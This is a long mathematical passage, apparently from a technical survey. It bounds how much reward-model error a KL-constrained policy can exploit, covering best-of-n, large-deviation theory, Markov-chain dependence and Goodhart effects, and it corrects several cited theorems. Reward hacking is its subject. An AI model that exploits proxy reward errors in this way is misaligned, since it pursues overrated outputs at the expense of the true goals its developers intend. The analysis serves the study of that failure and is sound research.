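Yang and colleagues prove only that the divergence per token is vanishingly small, though they sometimes write that the divergence itself is. The total divergence generally grows. With Gaussian errors and a budget of $\log n$, it is 0.45 nats for $n=16$, 0.77 for a thousand samples and 1.07 for a million. This growth follows from Cramér's more exact formula, in which the probability that a reference output has an average error of $a(\delta)$ is smaller than $e^{-m\delta}$ by a factor of order $\sqrt m$. The winner's total error is therefore typically about $(\log m)/(2\lambda)$ below the optimum, and the total divergence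 grows like $\frac12\log m$, which is negligible per token.

Best-of-n also makes the tokens depend on each other. In one example, each sample is two tokens drawn from the reference policy, and under best-of-2 each position has a 33.4% chance of containing the highest-reward token. If the positions were independent, both would contain it 11.2% of the time. The actual figure is 7.8%, because a pair with only one such token is often selected.

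### How long is long enough?

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with output length. At 0.11 nats per token, an output of 10 tokens needs 3 samples, 100 tokens need about 60,000, and 200 tokens need 3.6 billion. More realistically, $n$ is fixed and the output is long. If the tokens are independent, the total error is then approximately Gaussian, so the Gaussian columns of the earlier table apply, and best-of-16 gets about 92% of the limit however long the output is.

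Yang and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a vocabulary of three tokens. The reference policy draws them with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%, and the reward favours the first most and the second least. For sequences of 10 tokens and 0.11 nats per token, they call the average token frequencies of best-of-3 remarkably close to the optimal ones.

| Policy | First token | Second token | Third token |
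|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Best-of-3 | 30% | 21% | 49% |
| Optimal at 0.11 nats per token | 39% | 16% | 45% |
| Optimal at 0.043 nats per token | 31% | 21% | 48% |

By this calculation, best-of-3 gets only about halfway from the reference to the optimum. The gap arises because that optimum has a budget of $\log 3=1.1$ nats, while best-of-3 has a divergence of at most $\log3-\frac23=0.43$ nats, or 0.043 per token. The optimum at that smaller divergence nearly coincides with best-of-3. Setting the budget to $\log n$ makes no difference in the limit of long outputs, but it matters a lot for $n=3$.

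They also compared the two policies on single outputs, using random reference distributions and rewards equal to the logarithms of a second random distribution $q$. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum was at most 0.01 nats for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 possible outputs, it was below 0.5 nats. They call the first result striking but do not explain it.

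The way the rewards were generated may explain part of the agreement. A common way to make a random distribution is to draw uniform random numbers and rescale them to sum to one. If $q$ was made this way, the rewards were logarithms of uniform numbers, up to a constant. Such logarithms have exactly the reversed exponential distribution for which best-of-n is optimal. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about reward models whose scores have a longer upper tail.

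### The spread of the winning error

Yang and colleagues also prove a large-deviation theorem for outputs of the *optimal* policy. Let $p_\lambda$ be its token distribution, and let $p_t$ be the tilted distribution whose mean is $t$. The probability that the average reward per token is near $t$ falls off like

$$e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\lambda)}.$$

This is Cramér's theorem with $p_\lambda$ in place of the reference, because tilting a tilted distribution gives another tilted distribution. The reward of best-of-n is conjectured to obey the same law with the same rate.

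The conjecture is false, and a short argument with errors in place of rewards shows why. Write $a$ for $a(\delta)$, and suppose that the budget isn't so large that the curve has gone flat, so $I(a)=\delta$. For $t$ above $a$, the KL identity gives the optimal policy's rate as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\lambda)=I(t)-\delta-\lambda(t-a).$$

Best-of-n averages $t$ or more only if at least one of its $e^{m\delta}$ draws does. By Chernoff's bound, the probability of this is at most $e^{-m(I(t)-\delta)}$, so the decay rate is larger by at least $\lambda(t-a)$.

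Below $a$ the difference is much greater. The winner can average less than $t$ only if every draw does. Balasundaram and Rameshwar don't discuss the conjecture, but a step in their proof bounds the probability of that happening by roughly $e^{-e^{\gamma m}}$ for some $\gamma>0$, which falls faster than any exponential in $m$.

Suppose each of 50 tokens has an independent Gaussian error with variance 1 and $\delta=0.5$, so the optimal policy has a mean error of 1 per token. The error averages more than 1.2 per token in about 8% of this policy's outputs, and less than 0.8 in another 8%. For best-of-n with $n=e^{25}$, the probability of averaging more than 1.2 is less than one in a million, and the probability of averaging less than 0.8 is about $e^{-555}$. The two policies have nearly the same mean error per token, but the error varies far less between best-of-n outputs. A few outputs therefore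 give a more stable estimate of exploited error for best-of-n than for a trained policy with the same mean.

### A bound for finite n

Mroueh gives a bound on the divergence between the two policies that doesn't require long outputs or independent tokens. For scores between $-M$ and $M$, with the tilted policy at a budget of $\log n$ nats, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-n}\,\|\,P_\lambda)\;\le\;\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda M\,\big(e^{2\lambda M}-1\big)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

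The last factor seems to show that the two policies converge as $n$ grows. But $\lambda$ depends on $n$. A tilted policy's divergence is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[X]-\Lambda(\lambda)$, which is at most $2\lambda M$ for scores in this range, so a budget of $\log n$ requires $e^{2\lambda M}\ge n$. Substituting this shows that the right side is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\frac{(n-1)\log n}{\sqrt n},$$

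which increases with $n$. It is 13 nats for $n=16$ and 274 for $n=1{,}000$.

A much simpler bound is tighter than Mroueh's for every $n\ge3$. If scores lie between $-M$ and $M$, the mean scores of two policies differ by at most $2M$, so by the shortfall formula the divergence is at most $2\lambda M$. Mroueh's inequality is correct, but it doesn't show that best-of-n approaches the optimal policy.

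### Tokens that depend on earlier tokens

The memoryless assumption is the least realistic part of the long-output result, since each token a language model generates depends on the previous ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar replace it with a *Markov chain*, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. They assume that the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two successive states of the chain, and that the chain can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period.

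The proof is similar, but it uses a version of Sanov's theorem for counts of transitions between states instead of counts of single tokens. As before, best-of-n with $n=e^{m\delta}$ matches the optimal policy's reward per token, and the divergence per token goes to zero. So the agreement doesn't require the tokens to be independent.

Both theorems require the reward to be a sum of local terms. A penalty for repeating words has this form, but a typical reward model's score may depend on a single wrong step anywhere in the response. For such a score, neither theorem shows that best-of-n approaches the limit as outputs get longer.

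## What changes when the budget is spread over many tokens or steps?

A language model writes its output one token at a time, but we have mostly treated the finished output as a single object. The limit on exploited error holds either way. Looking at the steps shows that how the limit grows with length depends on whether the KL budget covers the whole sequence or each step, and on how long an error persists once it starts.

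### The chain rule

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of $Q(y)/P(y)$ is therefore a sum with one term per token. Averaging over sequences from $Q$ gives the *chain rule*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\,|\,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\,|\,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and each term compares the two policies' next-token distributions after the same text, sampled from the optimized policy $Q$. Suppose the reference policy starts with A or B equally often and the optimized one starts with A 90% of the time, which uses 0.368 nats. If the next token's divergence is 0.2 nats after A and 1 nat after B, the total is $0.368+0.9\times0.2+0.1\times1=0.648$ nats. A developer who measured the second step on text from the reference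 policy would get a total of 0.968 nats.

The chain rule also works for other ways of splitting an output. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) sorts an agent's outputs into states and splits the divergence into a part for the choice of state and a part for the choice of output within the state. If the error depends only on the state, the second part can't raise the error, and we can use the first part alone as $K$. Birrell, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet (2020), in *Quantification of Model Uncertainty on Path-Space via Goal-Oriented Relative Entropy*, develop this idea in general. They measure the divergence only on the information that the quantity of interest depends on, which can tighten the bound.

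### Independent steps

Suppose that the reference policy draws $m$ steps independently from one distribution, and that the total error is the sum of the errors at each step. Let $\Lambda$ and $a(K)$ be the cumulant generating function and the exploitable-error curve for one step. Independence makes the cumulant generating function of the total $m\Lambda(\lambda)$, so the largest total error within $K$ nats is

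$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{K+m\Lambda(\lambda)}{\lambda}=m\,\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{K/m+\Lambda(\lambda)}{\lambda}=m\,a(K/m).$$

This limit applies to every policy within the budget, including policies whose steps depend on each other. When a tilted policy attains the one-step limit, tilting every step with the same $\lambda$ attains the limit for the total, using $K/m$ nats per step. An even split is best because $a(K)$ is concave, so moving budget from one step to another reduces the first step's error by more than it increases the second's. Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang (2016) prove the same scaling when both models have independent steps, in *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification*.

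If the budget is a fixed $k$ nats per step, the largest total error is $m\,a(k)$, which grows in proportion to the length. With a fixed total budget, each step's share shrinks as $m$ grows, and the small-budget expansion from earlier gives

$$m\,a(K/m)=\sigma\sqrt{2mK}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\sigma^2}K+O\big(1/\sqrt m\big).$$

The first term depends only on the variance of a single step, so for long sequences all light-tailed errors with the same variance have nearly the same limit. This is because the total of many independent errors is roughly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, and a fixed budget $K$ moves its mean by about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations.

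The table uses centred exponential errors with variance 1.

| Steps | Largest total error, 2 nats in total | Square-root formula, 2 nats in total | Largest total error, 0.02 nats per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.51 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 7.72 | 6.32 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 21.4 | 20 | 21.4 |
| 1,000 | 64.6 | 63.2 | 214 |
| 10,000 | 201.3 | 200 | 2,136 |

Spreading 2 nats evenly over 100 steps adds 21.4 to the total, while using them all on one step adds only 3.51. As the number of steps grows, the difference between the second and third columns approaches $2K/3$, or 1.33, which becomes negligible relative to the total.

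The square-root formula takes many more steps to become accurate when the error is rare and large. Suppose each step has the flaw from earlier, an error of 100 with probability 0.001. A budget of 2 nats spread over 100 steps can raise the expected total error by 114, but the formula gives 63. Over 10,000 steps, the same budget can raise it by 696, and the formula gives 632. For this flaw, the formula is accurate only when the budget per step is much smaller than 0.001 nats.

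### Why Pinsker's inequality gets worse with length

Pinsker's inequality depends on the range of the error, which grows like $m$ for a sum of $m$ errors. If the errors are independent, the sum's standard deviation grows only like $\sqrt m$, so the inequality is too loose by a further factor of about $\sqrt m$.

For example, let the error at each step be +1 or −1 with equal probability, with a budget of 0.02 nats per step. The average error per step can reach 0.199 for any number of steps. Pinsker's inequality, applied to all $m$ steps together, bounds this average by $\sqrt{0.04\,m}$. The bound is 0.2 for a single step, which is close to the exact value, but it rises to 1, the largest possible average error, at 25 steps and to 2 at 100 steps.

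Katsoulakis and colleagues find that none of several other classical inequalities gives a useful bound on averages over long sequences. Some converge to a bound that holds for any two distributions. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound that we used with Rényi divergence grows exponentially. For the best policy in this example, it is 0.199 at one step, 0.69 at 100 and 3.5 at 200. That bound protects against heavy tails in a single output, but it is very loose for a long sequence of light-tailed steps.

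### Steps that depend on each other

In real text the errors aren't independent. A response that begins by agreeing with a user's mistake will probably keep agreeing with it. We can still define the cumulant generating function of the total error $S_m$ and divide it by the number of steps. Suppose this converges to some function as the sequence gets longer:

$$\Lambda(\lambda)=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda S_m}\big].$$

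The limit on total error is exact at every length, with $\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda S_m}]$ in the formula. If we set the budget to $mk$ nats and divide by $m$, the limit on the average error per step approaches

$$a(k)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{k+\Lambda(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

This is the same formula as before, with the growth rate in place of the one-step function.

The *Gärtner–Ellis theorem* extends Cramér's theorem to dependent errors. It requires the limiting $\Lambda$ to be finite around zero, differentiable wherever it is finite, and steep. Under the reference policy, the probability that the average error is at least $a$ then falls off like $e^{-mI(a)}$, where $I$ is the Legendre transform of the new $\Lambda$. Chernoff's argument again gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from tilting the distribution of the whole sequence by $e^{\lambda S_m}$, which makes an average near $\Lambda'(\lambda)$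 typical.

For a Markov chain with finitely many states we can calculate $\Lambda$. Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $y$, and let $X(y)$ be the error in state $y$. The mean of $e^{\lambda S_m}$ is a sum over all paths, and each path contributes a product of factors $p(x,y)\,e^{\lambda X(y)}$. Such a sum is a matrix power. If $M_\lambda$ is the matrix with these factors as entries, $\pi$ is the distribution of the starting state and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, then

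$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda S_m}\big]=\pi\,M_\lambda^{\,m}\,\mathbf 1.$$

If the chain can get from any state to any other, $M_\lambda$ has a positive largest eigenvalue $\rho(\lambda)$ by the Perron–Frobenius theorem. This eigenvalue sets the growth rate of the powers of $M_\lambda$, so $\Lambda(\lambda)=\log\rho(\lambda)$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use an eigenvalue of this kind to compare best-of-n with the optimal policy for Markov-chain language models.

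### A chain with two states

Let the text be either in a good state with error −1 or in a bad state with error +1. At each step it stays in its current state with probability $s$ and switches otherwise. Under the reference policy it spends half its time in each state, so the mean error is zero. The tilted matrix is

$$M_\lambda=\begin{pmatrix}s\,e^{-\lambda}&(1-s)\,e^{\lambda}\\(1-s)\,e^{-\lambda}&s\,e^{\lambda}\end{pmatrix},$$

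and solving the quadratic equation for its eigenvalues gives

$$\Lambda(\lambda)=\log\Big(s\cosh\lambda+\sqrt{s^2\cosh^2\lambda-(2s-1)}\Big).$$

With $s=1/2$ the steps are independent, and this reduces to $\log\cosh\lambda$, the function for a single coin flip. The table shows the limit for three values of $s$ at 0.02 nats per step.

| Probability of staying, $s$ | Variance of the total, per step | Square-root formula | Largest average error |
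|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.199 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.572 |

All three chains have the same error distribution at any single step. Compared with independent errors, the same budget permits almost three times the average error when errors persist, and about a third when they tend to alternate.

We can see why by looking at the optimal policy for $s=0.9$. Its transition probabilities are

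$$q(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y)\,e^{\lambda X(y)}\,u(y)}{\rho(\lambda)\,u(x)},$$

where $u$ is the eigenvector that satisfies $M_\lambda u=\rho(\lambda)u$. Here $\lambda$ is 0.0775, and $u$ is 1.77 times as large for the bad state as for the good one, because a bad state now makes more bad states likely later. The policy raises the probability of entering the bad state from 10% to 18.7% and lowers the probability of leaving it from 10% to 5.1%. The text then spends 79% of its time in the bad state, in runs of about 20 steps instead of 10. With independent steps, 0.02 nats per step raises the share of bad steps only from 50% to 60%. The persistent chain continues most errors by itself, so the policy needs little extra KL to keep them going.

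For small budgets, the variance of the total determines the size of this effect. Dupuis and colleagues show in their 2015 paper that the variance in the square-root formula becomes the *integrated autocorrelation*, the variance of one step plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later steps. In the persistent chain, errors $j$ steps apart have covariance $0.8^j$, so the integrated autocorrelation is $1+2(0.8+0.8^2+\cdots)=9$. With a fixed total budget, the largest total error therefore approaches $3\sqrt{2mK}$ instead of $\sqrt{2mK}$.

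If the chain never switches, the first state fixes the error at every later step. A policy that always starts in the bad state uses $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, and has an error of +1 at every step, so its total error grows in proportion to the length of the text even though the total budget is fixed. Errors decided by the first few tokens behave similarly, and dividing the budget by the number of tokens would badly understate how much error a policy can exploit.

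### Bounds for whole paths

Dupuis and colleagues developed these results to bound averages over long simulation runs. For two stationary Markov chains, the divergence between runs of $T$ transitions is $T$ times a constant, the *relative entropy rate*, plus the divergence between the distributions of the starting state. In the persistent chain above, the optimal policy uses 2 nats over 100 transitions, and another 0.17 nats if it draws its starting state from its long-run distribution. For long runs, their Theorem 3.4 bounds the change in the average using only the relative entropy rate and the limiting $\Lambda$.

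The rate is an average over the states that the changed process visits, which can be hard to calculate, so Katsoulakis and colleagues also give a version that uses the largest divergence at any state. For the optimal policy in our example, the divergence is 0.035 nats per step in the good state and 0.016 in the bad one. Using 0.035 for both states gives a limit of 0.72 on the average error, while the policy's actual average error is 0.57. A developer who caps the KL at every token gets a valid limit, but a looser one than the average KL would give.

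Birrell and Rey-Bellet remove the assumption that the changed process is a Markov chain. Only the reference process has to be one. This matters for trained policies, because training can make a token depend on the whole text before it. For one class of continuous-time processes they obtain an explicit limit on the average,

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\eta}+M\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the divergence per unit of time. It has the form of the sub-gamma limit from earlier. The constants $\sigma^2$ and $M$ are both proportional to a number that is larger when the process may return to equilibrium more slowly, so persistence raises this limit too. Most of their bounds work best for processes that look the same run forwards and backwards, and they warn that the bounds can be useless for others. Text doesn't look the same backwards, so the method may not give good numbers for language models.

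### The same matrix in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same mathematical structure, with reward in place of error. In *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2021) subtract a constant from the reward so that it is never positive, then suppose that the agent survives each step with probability $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the shifted reward for that step. Surviving a long run is a rare event, and conditioning on it produces the tilted distribution over whole runs, which solves the penalized problem with penalty coefficient $1/\lambda$.

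The probability of surviving many steps shrinks like a power of the largest eigenvalue of the tilted matrix. The logarithm of that eigenvalue, divided by $\lambda$, is the highest achievable value of reward minus KL penalty per step. In the persistent chain with error as the reward, that value is $0.572-0.02/0.0775\approx0.314$. The eigenvector gives the optimal policy, so we don't need to search over policies. The long-run answer is accurate once the second eigenvalue's contribution is negligible. In our chain, that contribution is multiplied by 0.76 at each step, so after 20 steps it is about 0.4% of its initial size.

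When the environment is random, the tilted distribution changes the environment's behaviour as well as the agent's, as if the agent could choose the environment's random outcomes. Arriojas and colleagues solve this version of the problem and note that the environment stays unchanged if it is deterministic, as it is when a model writes text. For an agent that uses tools or talks to people, the eigenvalue still gives a valid upper limit, but the limit can be too high, for the same reason it was too high when prompts were treated as part of the output.

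Later work has made the method more practical for control problems. *EVAL* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) trains neural networks to approximate the eigenvector instead of writing out the matrix, and reports that this compares favourably with other methods on standard control tasks. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) uses the eigenvectors to find policies that visit all parts of a maze as evenly as possible. Applying the calculation to a language model is much harder because the model's state is the entire text so far, which makes the matrix far too large to write down.

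### Nats per token and nats per sequence

A KL figure for a language model can refer to a whole response or to an average token, and the two can differ by a factor of hundreds. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens. For Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations, the KL targets of 6 and 10 nats amount to 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

If the errors at each token are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, a policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can reach a total error of 22 over 24 tokens and 141 over 1,000. The average error per token falls from 0.91 to 0.14 as the length grows. So a developer needs to know the length and whether the harm depends on the total error or the average.

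When responses vary in length, the chain rule still applies if we add up the terms until the response ends. Birrell and colleagues use the divergence up to such a stopping time because the divergence over an unlimited run is usually infinite. Stopping or continuing is itself a choice of token, so a policy uses some KL to learn to write longer responses, but its average KL per token can still fall. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and uses 10 nats, and training then adds 400 tokens that use 0.005 nats each. The KL of the response rises to 12 nats, but the average per token drops from 0.1 to 0.024 nats.

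Averaging per token and then over responses can also understate the divergence. Suppose half of a policy's responses have 100 tokens at 0.01 nats each, and the other half have 1,000 tokens at 0.03 nats each. The KL per sequence is the mean of 1 and 30, or 15.5 nats. Multiplying the average per-token figure of 0.02 by the mean length of 550 gives only 11 nats.

If the error isn't a sum over tokens, the limit is the curve for whole responses, evaluated at their total KL. With 10 nats, a policy can always produce a kind of response that the reference policy produces once in 22,000 times. If those responses are 500 tokens long, the average KL is only 0.02 nats per token.

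## How much of the permitted error does a policy that optimizes the proxy exploit?

The exploitable-error curve $a(K)$ describes a policy that optimizes the proxy error $X$ alone. But training optimizes the proxy reward $U=V+X$, so part of the KL budget goes to raising the true reward $V$. The share that goes to raising $X$ depends on which variable has the longer upper tail and how they are related under the reference policy.

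### Tilting value and error together

It is convenient to shift $V$ as well, so that its mean under the reference policy is zero. The joint cumulant generating function has one tilt for each quantity:

$$\Lambda(s,t)=\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{sV+tX}\big].$$

Its Legendre transform is a rate function of two variables:

$$I(v,x)=\sup_{s,t}\{sv+tx-\Lambda(s,t)\}.$$

This is the least KL divergence at which a policy can both raise the true reward by $v$ and have exploited error $x$. The proof is the same as for error alone, with the tilt $e^{sV+tX}$ in place of $e^{\lambda X}$.

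The pairs $(v,x)$ with $I(v,x)\le K$ form a convex region in the plane. A policy that seeks only error goes to the point of this region with the largest $x$, where $s=0$. A policy that optimizes the proxy goes to the point with the largest sum $v+x$. By the earlier result, with $U$ in place of $X$, that policy reweights outputs by

$$e^{\lambda U}=e^{\lambda V}\,e^{\lambda X},$$

so it tilts value and error by the same $\lambda$. Nothing in the objective tells the two apart.

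If $V$ and $X$ are independent, $\Lambda(s,t)$ is the sum of a function of $s$ and a function of $t$. The rate function then splits into $I_V(v)+I_X(x)$, so we can calculate exactly how many nats the policy uses on error.

### Gaussian value and error

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are jointly Gaussian. Tilting by $\lambda$ raises the mean of $X$ by $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,U)$ and uses $\lambda^2\sigma_U^2/2$ nats. Solving for $\lambda$ gives

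$$\text{exploited error}=\sigma_X\sqrt{2K}\;\times\;\mathrm{corr}(X,U).$$

The first factor is the limit $a(K)$, so the policy exploits a share of the permitted error equal to the correlation between the error and the proxy. This is approximately true for other light-tailed distributions at small budgets.

Suppose the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent with standard deviations 2 and 1, and the KL budget is 2 nats. The correlation between the error and the proxy $V+X$ is then $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$. A policy that optimizes the proxy exploits 0.89 of error, out of a possible 2, and raises the true reward by 3.58, close to the 4 it would gain by optimizing $V$ directly. Shifting $V$ uses 1.6 nats of the budget, and shifting $X$ uses the other 0.4.

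Real errors are probably not independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption for Gaussians, but they model optimization as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold. They find that the true reward's share of the proxy reward approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)},$$

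which is also its share of the gain under a KL budget. They conclude that positive covariance is bad for the true reward when $V$ has the larger variance, because it lowers this share. That is correct for a fixed proxy score, but for a fixed KL budget the conclusion reverses. In the example, raising the correlation between $V$ and $X$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the share from 80% to 71%, yet the true reward rises by 3.78 instead of 3.58. The same nats now raise both quantities at once, and the exploited error grows to 1.51.

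Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between the proxy and the true reward goes to zero among the selected outputs, though the true reward keeps growing. They call this "benign" Goodhart. The correlation vanishes because the threshold selects outputs with nearly the same proxy reward. Under the tilted policy, the covariances of Gaussian variables don't change, so the correlation doesn't either.

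If the error $X$ has a strong negative covariance with the true reward $V$, optimizing the proxy can lower the true reward from the start. For example, if $V$ and $X$ have standard deviations 1 and 2 and a correlation of −0.8, optimizing the proxy with a KL budget of 2 nats lowers the true reward by 0.89 and produces an error of 3.58. A developer could discover this before training, because the proxy and the true reward are already negatively correlated under the reference policy.

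### When the error has the longer tail

Gaussian value and error grow in a fixed ratio. With unequal tails the ratio changes as the policy moves. Let $V$ be standard Gaussian and let $X$ be an independent, centred exponential error, so that both have variance 1. Then

$$v=\lambda,\qquad x=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda},\qquad K=\frac{\lambda^2}{2}+\Big[\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}+\log(1-\lambda)\Big],$$

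where the bracket is the part of the KL spent on error.

| Tilt $\lambda$ | KL (nats) | Rise in true reward | Exploited error | Limit $a(K)$ | Share of KL spent on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.24 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 7.10 | 0.9 | 9 | 9.45 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 94.9 | 0.99 | 99 | 99.5 | 99.5% |

The true reward never reaches 1, because $\lambda$ can't reach 1. Beyond 7.1 nats, further budget adds less than 0.1 to the true reward in total, and almost all of the further gain in the proxy is error. A policy that optimized $V$ directly would gain 3.77 with the same 7.1 nats.

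The result depends on the relative length of the tails. If $V$ were exponential with standard deviation 2 and $X$ exponential with standard deviation 1, $\lambda$ could not reach 0.5, so the exploited error would stay below 1 while the true reward grew without limit.

Kwa and colleagues state in their Theorem 4 that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed and $V$ has no upper limit, then the true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ goes to zero. They call an error heavy-tailed if $e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)$ goes to infinity for every positive $t$. An exponential error fails this test at $t=\tfrac12$, so it counts as light-tailed. The table is therefore a counterexample to the theorem, because the true reward approaches 1 as $\beta$ falls toward 1, and no optimal policy exists at $\beta=1$ or below.

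The problem doesn't show up in the printed proof because the proof is circular. It bounds the mean of $V$ from below by an expression that contains half the mean of $V$, and then assumes that half the mean is infinite.

The theorem becomes true if $\Lambda$ is finite at every $\lambda$ for both quantities, and a short argument proves it. Under independence the mean of $V$ is $\Lambda_V'(\lambda)$, whatever the error is. Since $\Lambda_V$ is convex and zero at the origin, for any level $m$

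$$\Lambda_V'(\lambda)\;\ge\;\frac{\Lambda_V(\lambda)}{\lambda}\;\ge\;m+\frac{\log P(V\ge m)}{\lambda},$$

and the right side tends to $m$ as $\lambda$ grows. Because $V$ is unbounded, $m$ can be as large as we like. Kwa and colleagues do use a stricter condition in their Theorem 6, which treats selection by a threshold. There $\Pr(X>t+1)/\Pr(X>t)$ must go to zero. For an exponential error the ratio stays at $1/e$, so Theorem 6 excludes it.

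### What measurements of reward models found

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues investigated which kind of tail reward models have. They used two open models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by a Llama chat model. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a statistic that settles at a constant value if a tail follows a power law.

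The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama text because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens. The best sequence they found by searching for high scores was far too improbable for its score to justify the KL. Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues when listing reward-model scores as an example of heavy tails, although these measurements mostly suggest light tails.

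This evidence is only partly reassuring. A sample of 16,000 outputs shows events with probabilities down to about 1 in 16,000, which corresponds to a budget of 9.7 nats, but it provides little information about larger budgets. "Light-tailed" also covers both Gaussian and exponential errors, which lead to very different results in the table above.

The measurements also concern $U$, while the theorems need the tail of $X$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, this makes little difference, because the mean of $e^{\lambda U}$ is then a product and $X$ must be light-tailed whenever $U$ is. Without independence, $X$ can be heavy-tailed even when $U$ is light-tailed. For example, the reward model might give ordinary scores to a few catastrophically bad outputs. Their errors would be enormous, but the distribution of scores would look unremarkable. Optimizing the proxy would not particularly favor these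 outputs, but the limit $a(K)$ would still be very large. Kwa and colleagues mention that $V$ and $X$ could both be heavy-tailed while $U$ is not, but they consider this unlikely in practice.

### Why the true reward can fall

Independence also rules out something that researchers often observe. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which the true reward first rose during optimization and then fell. As $\lambda$ increases, the mean true reward under the tilted policy changes at the rate

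$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[V]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V,U)=\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(V)+\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V,X),$$

where the subscript means that we compute the covariance under $P_\lambda$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent under the reference policy, they remain independent after tilting. The last term is then zero and the true reward can't fall. A decline requires that, among the outputs the policy now produces, overrated ones tend to be worse.

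Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that dependence explains the difference between their theorem and those experiments. They also suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even if open ones do not.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the effect of dependence as an extra factor. It models the reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious component. In the notation used here, optimization multiplies the probability of true reward $v$ by

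$$e^{\lambda v}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda X}\,\big|\,V=v\big].$$

The first factor favours good outputs. If errors are larger among bad outputs, the second favours bad ones, and it can win.

In a small example, half of the reference policy's answers are good, with $V=1$ and no error. The other half are bad, with $V=0$. One in ten of the bad answers contains a trick that makes the reward model overrate the answer by 3.

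| Tilt $\lambda$ | KL (nats) | Good answers | Answers with the trick | Exploited error | Limit on exploited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.096 | 55% | 15% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.93 | 0.44 | 50% | 32% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 15% | 83% | 2.34 | 2.37 |

At first the policy mainly replaces ordinary bad answers, which score 0, with good ones, which score 1. The share of good answers peaks when the policy's mean score reaches 1. After that, good answers score below the mean, so further optimization makes them less common. At 0.44 nats, the share of good answers has fallen back to its starting value, although the mean score is much higher.

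Dependence between the error and the true reward can matter even when errors aren't larger among bad outputs. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward $V$ is standard Gaussian, and the error $X$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They select outputs whose $U$ exceeds a rising threshold, and they give the limit of the mean true reward as 0. The correct limit is 1, because among outputs with $V$ in that interval, those near 1 need the least error to pass. The example still supports their point, since the mean true reward stays bounded even though $V$ and $X$ are both light-tailed.

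When the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true reward, optimizing the proxy can push the true reward down to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form in which outputs with a low true reward tend to have larger errors. In this example, the true reward falls like $m^{-(b-1)}$ as the threshold $m$ rises, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail, so the true reward falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

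### Whether there is only one peak

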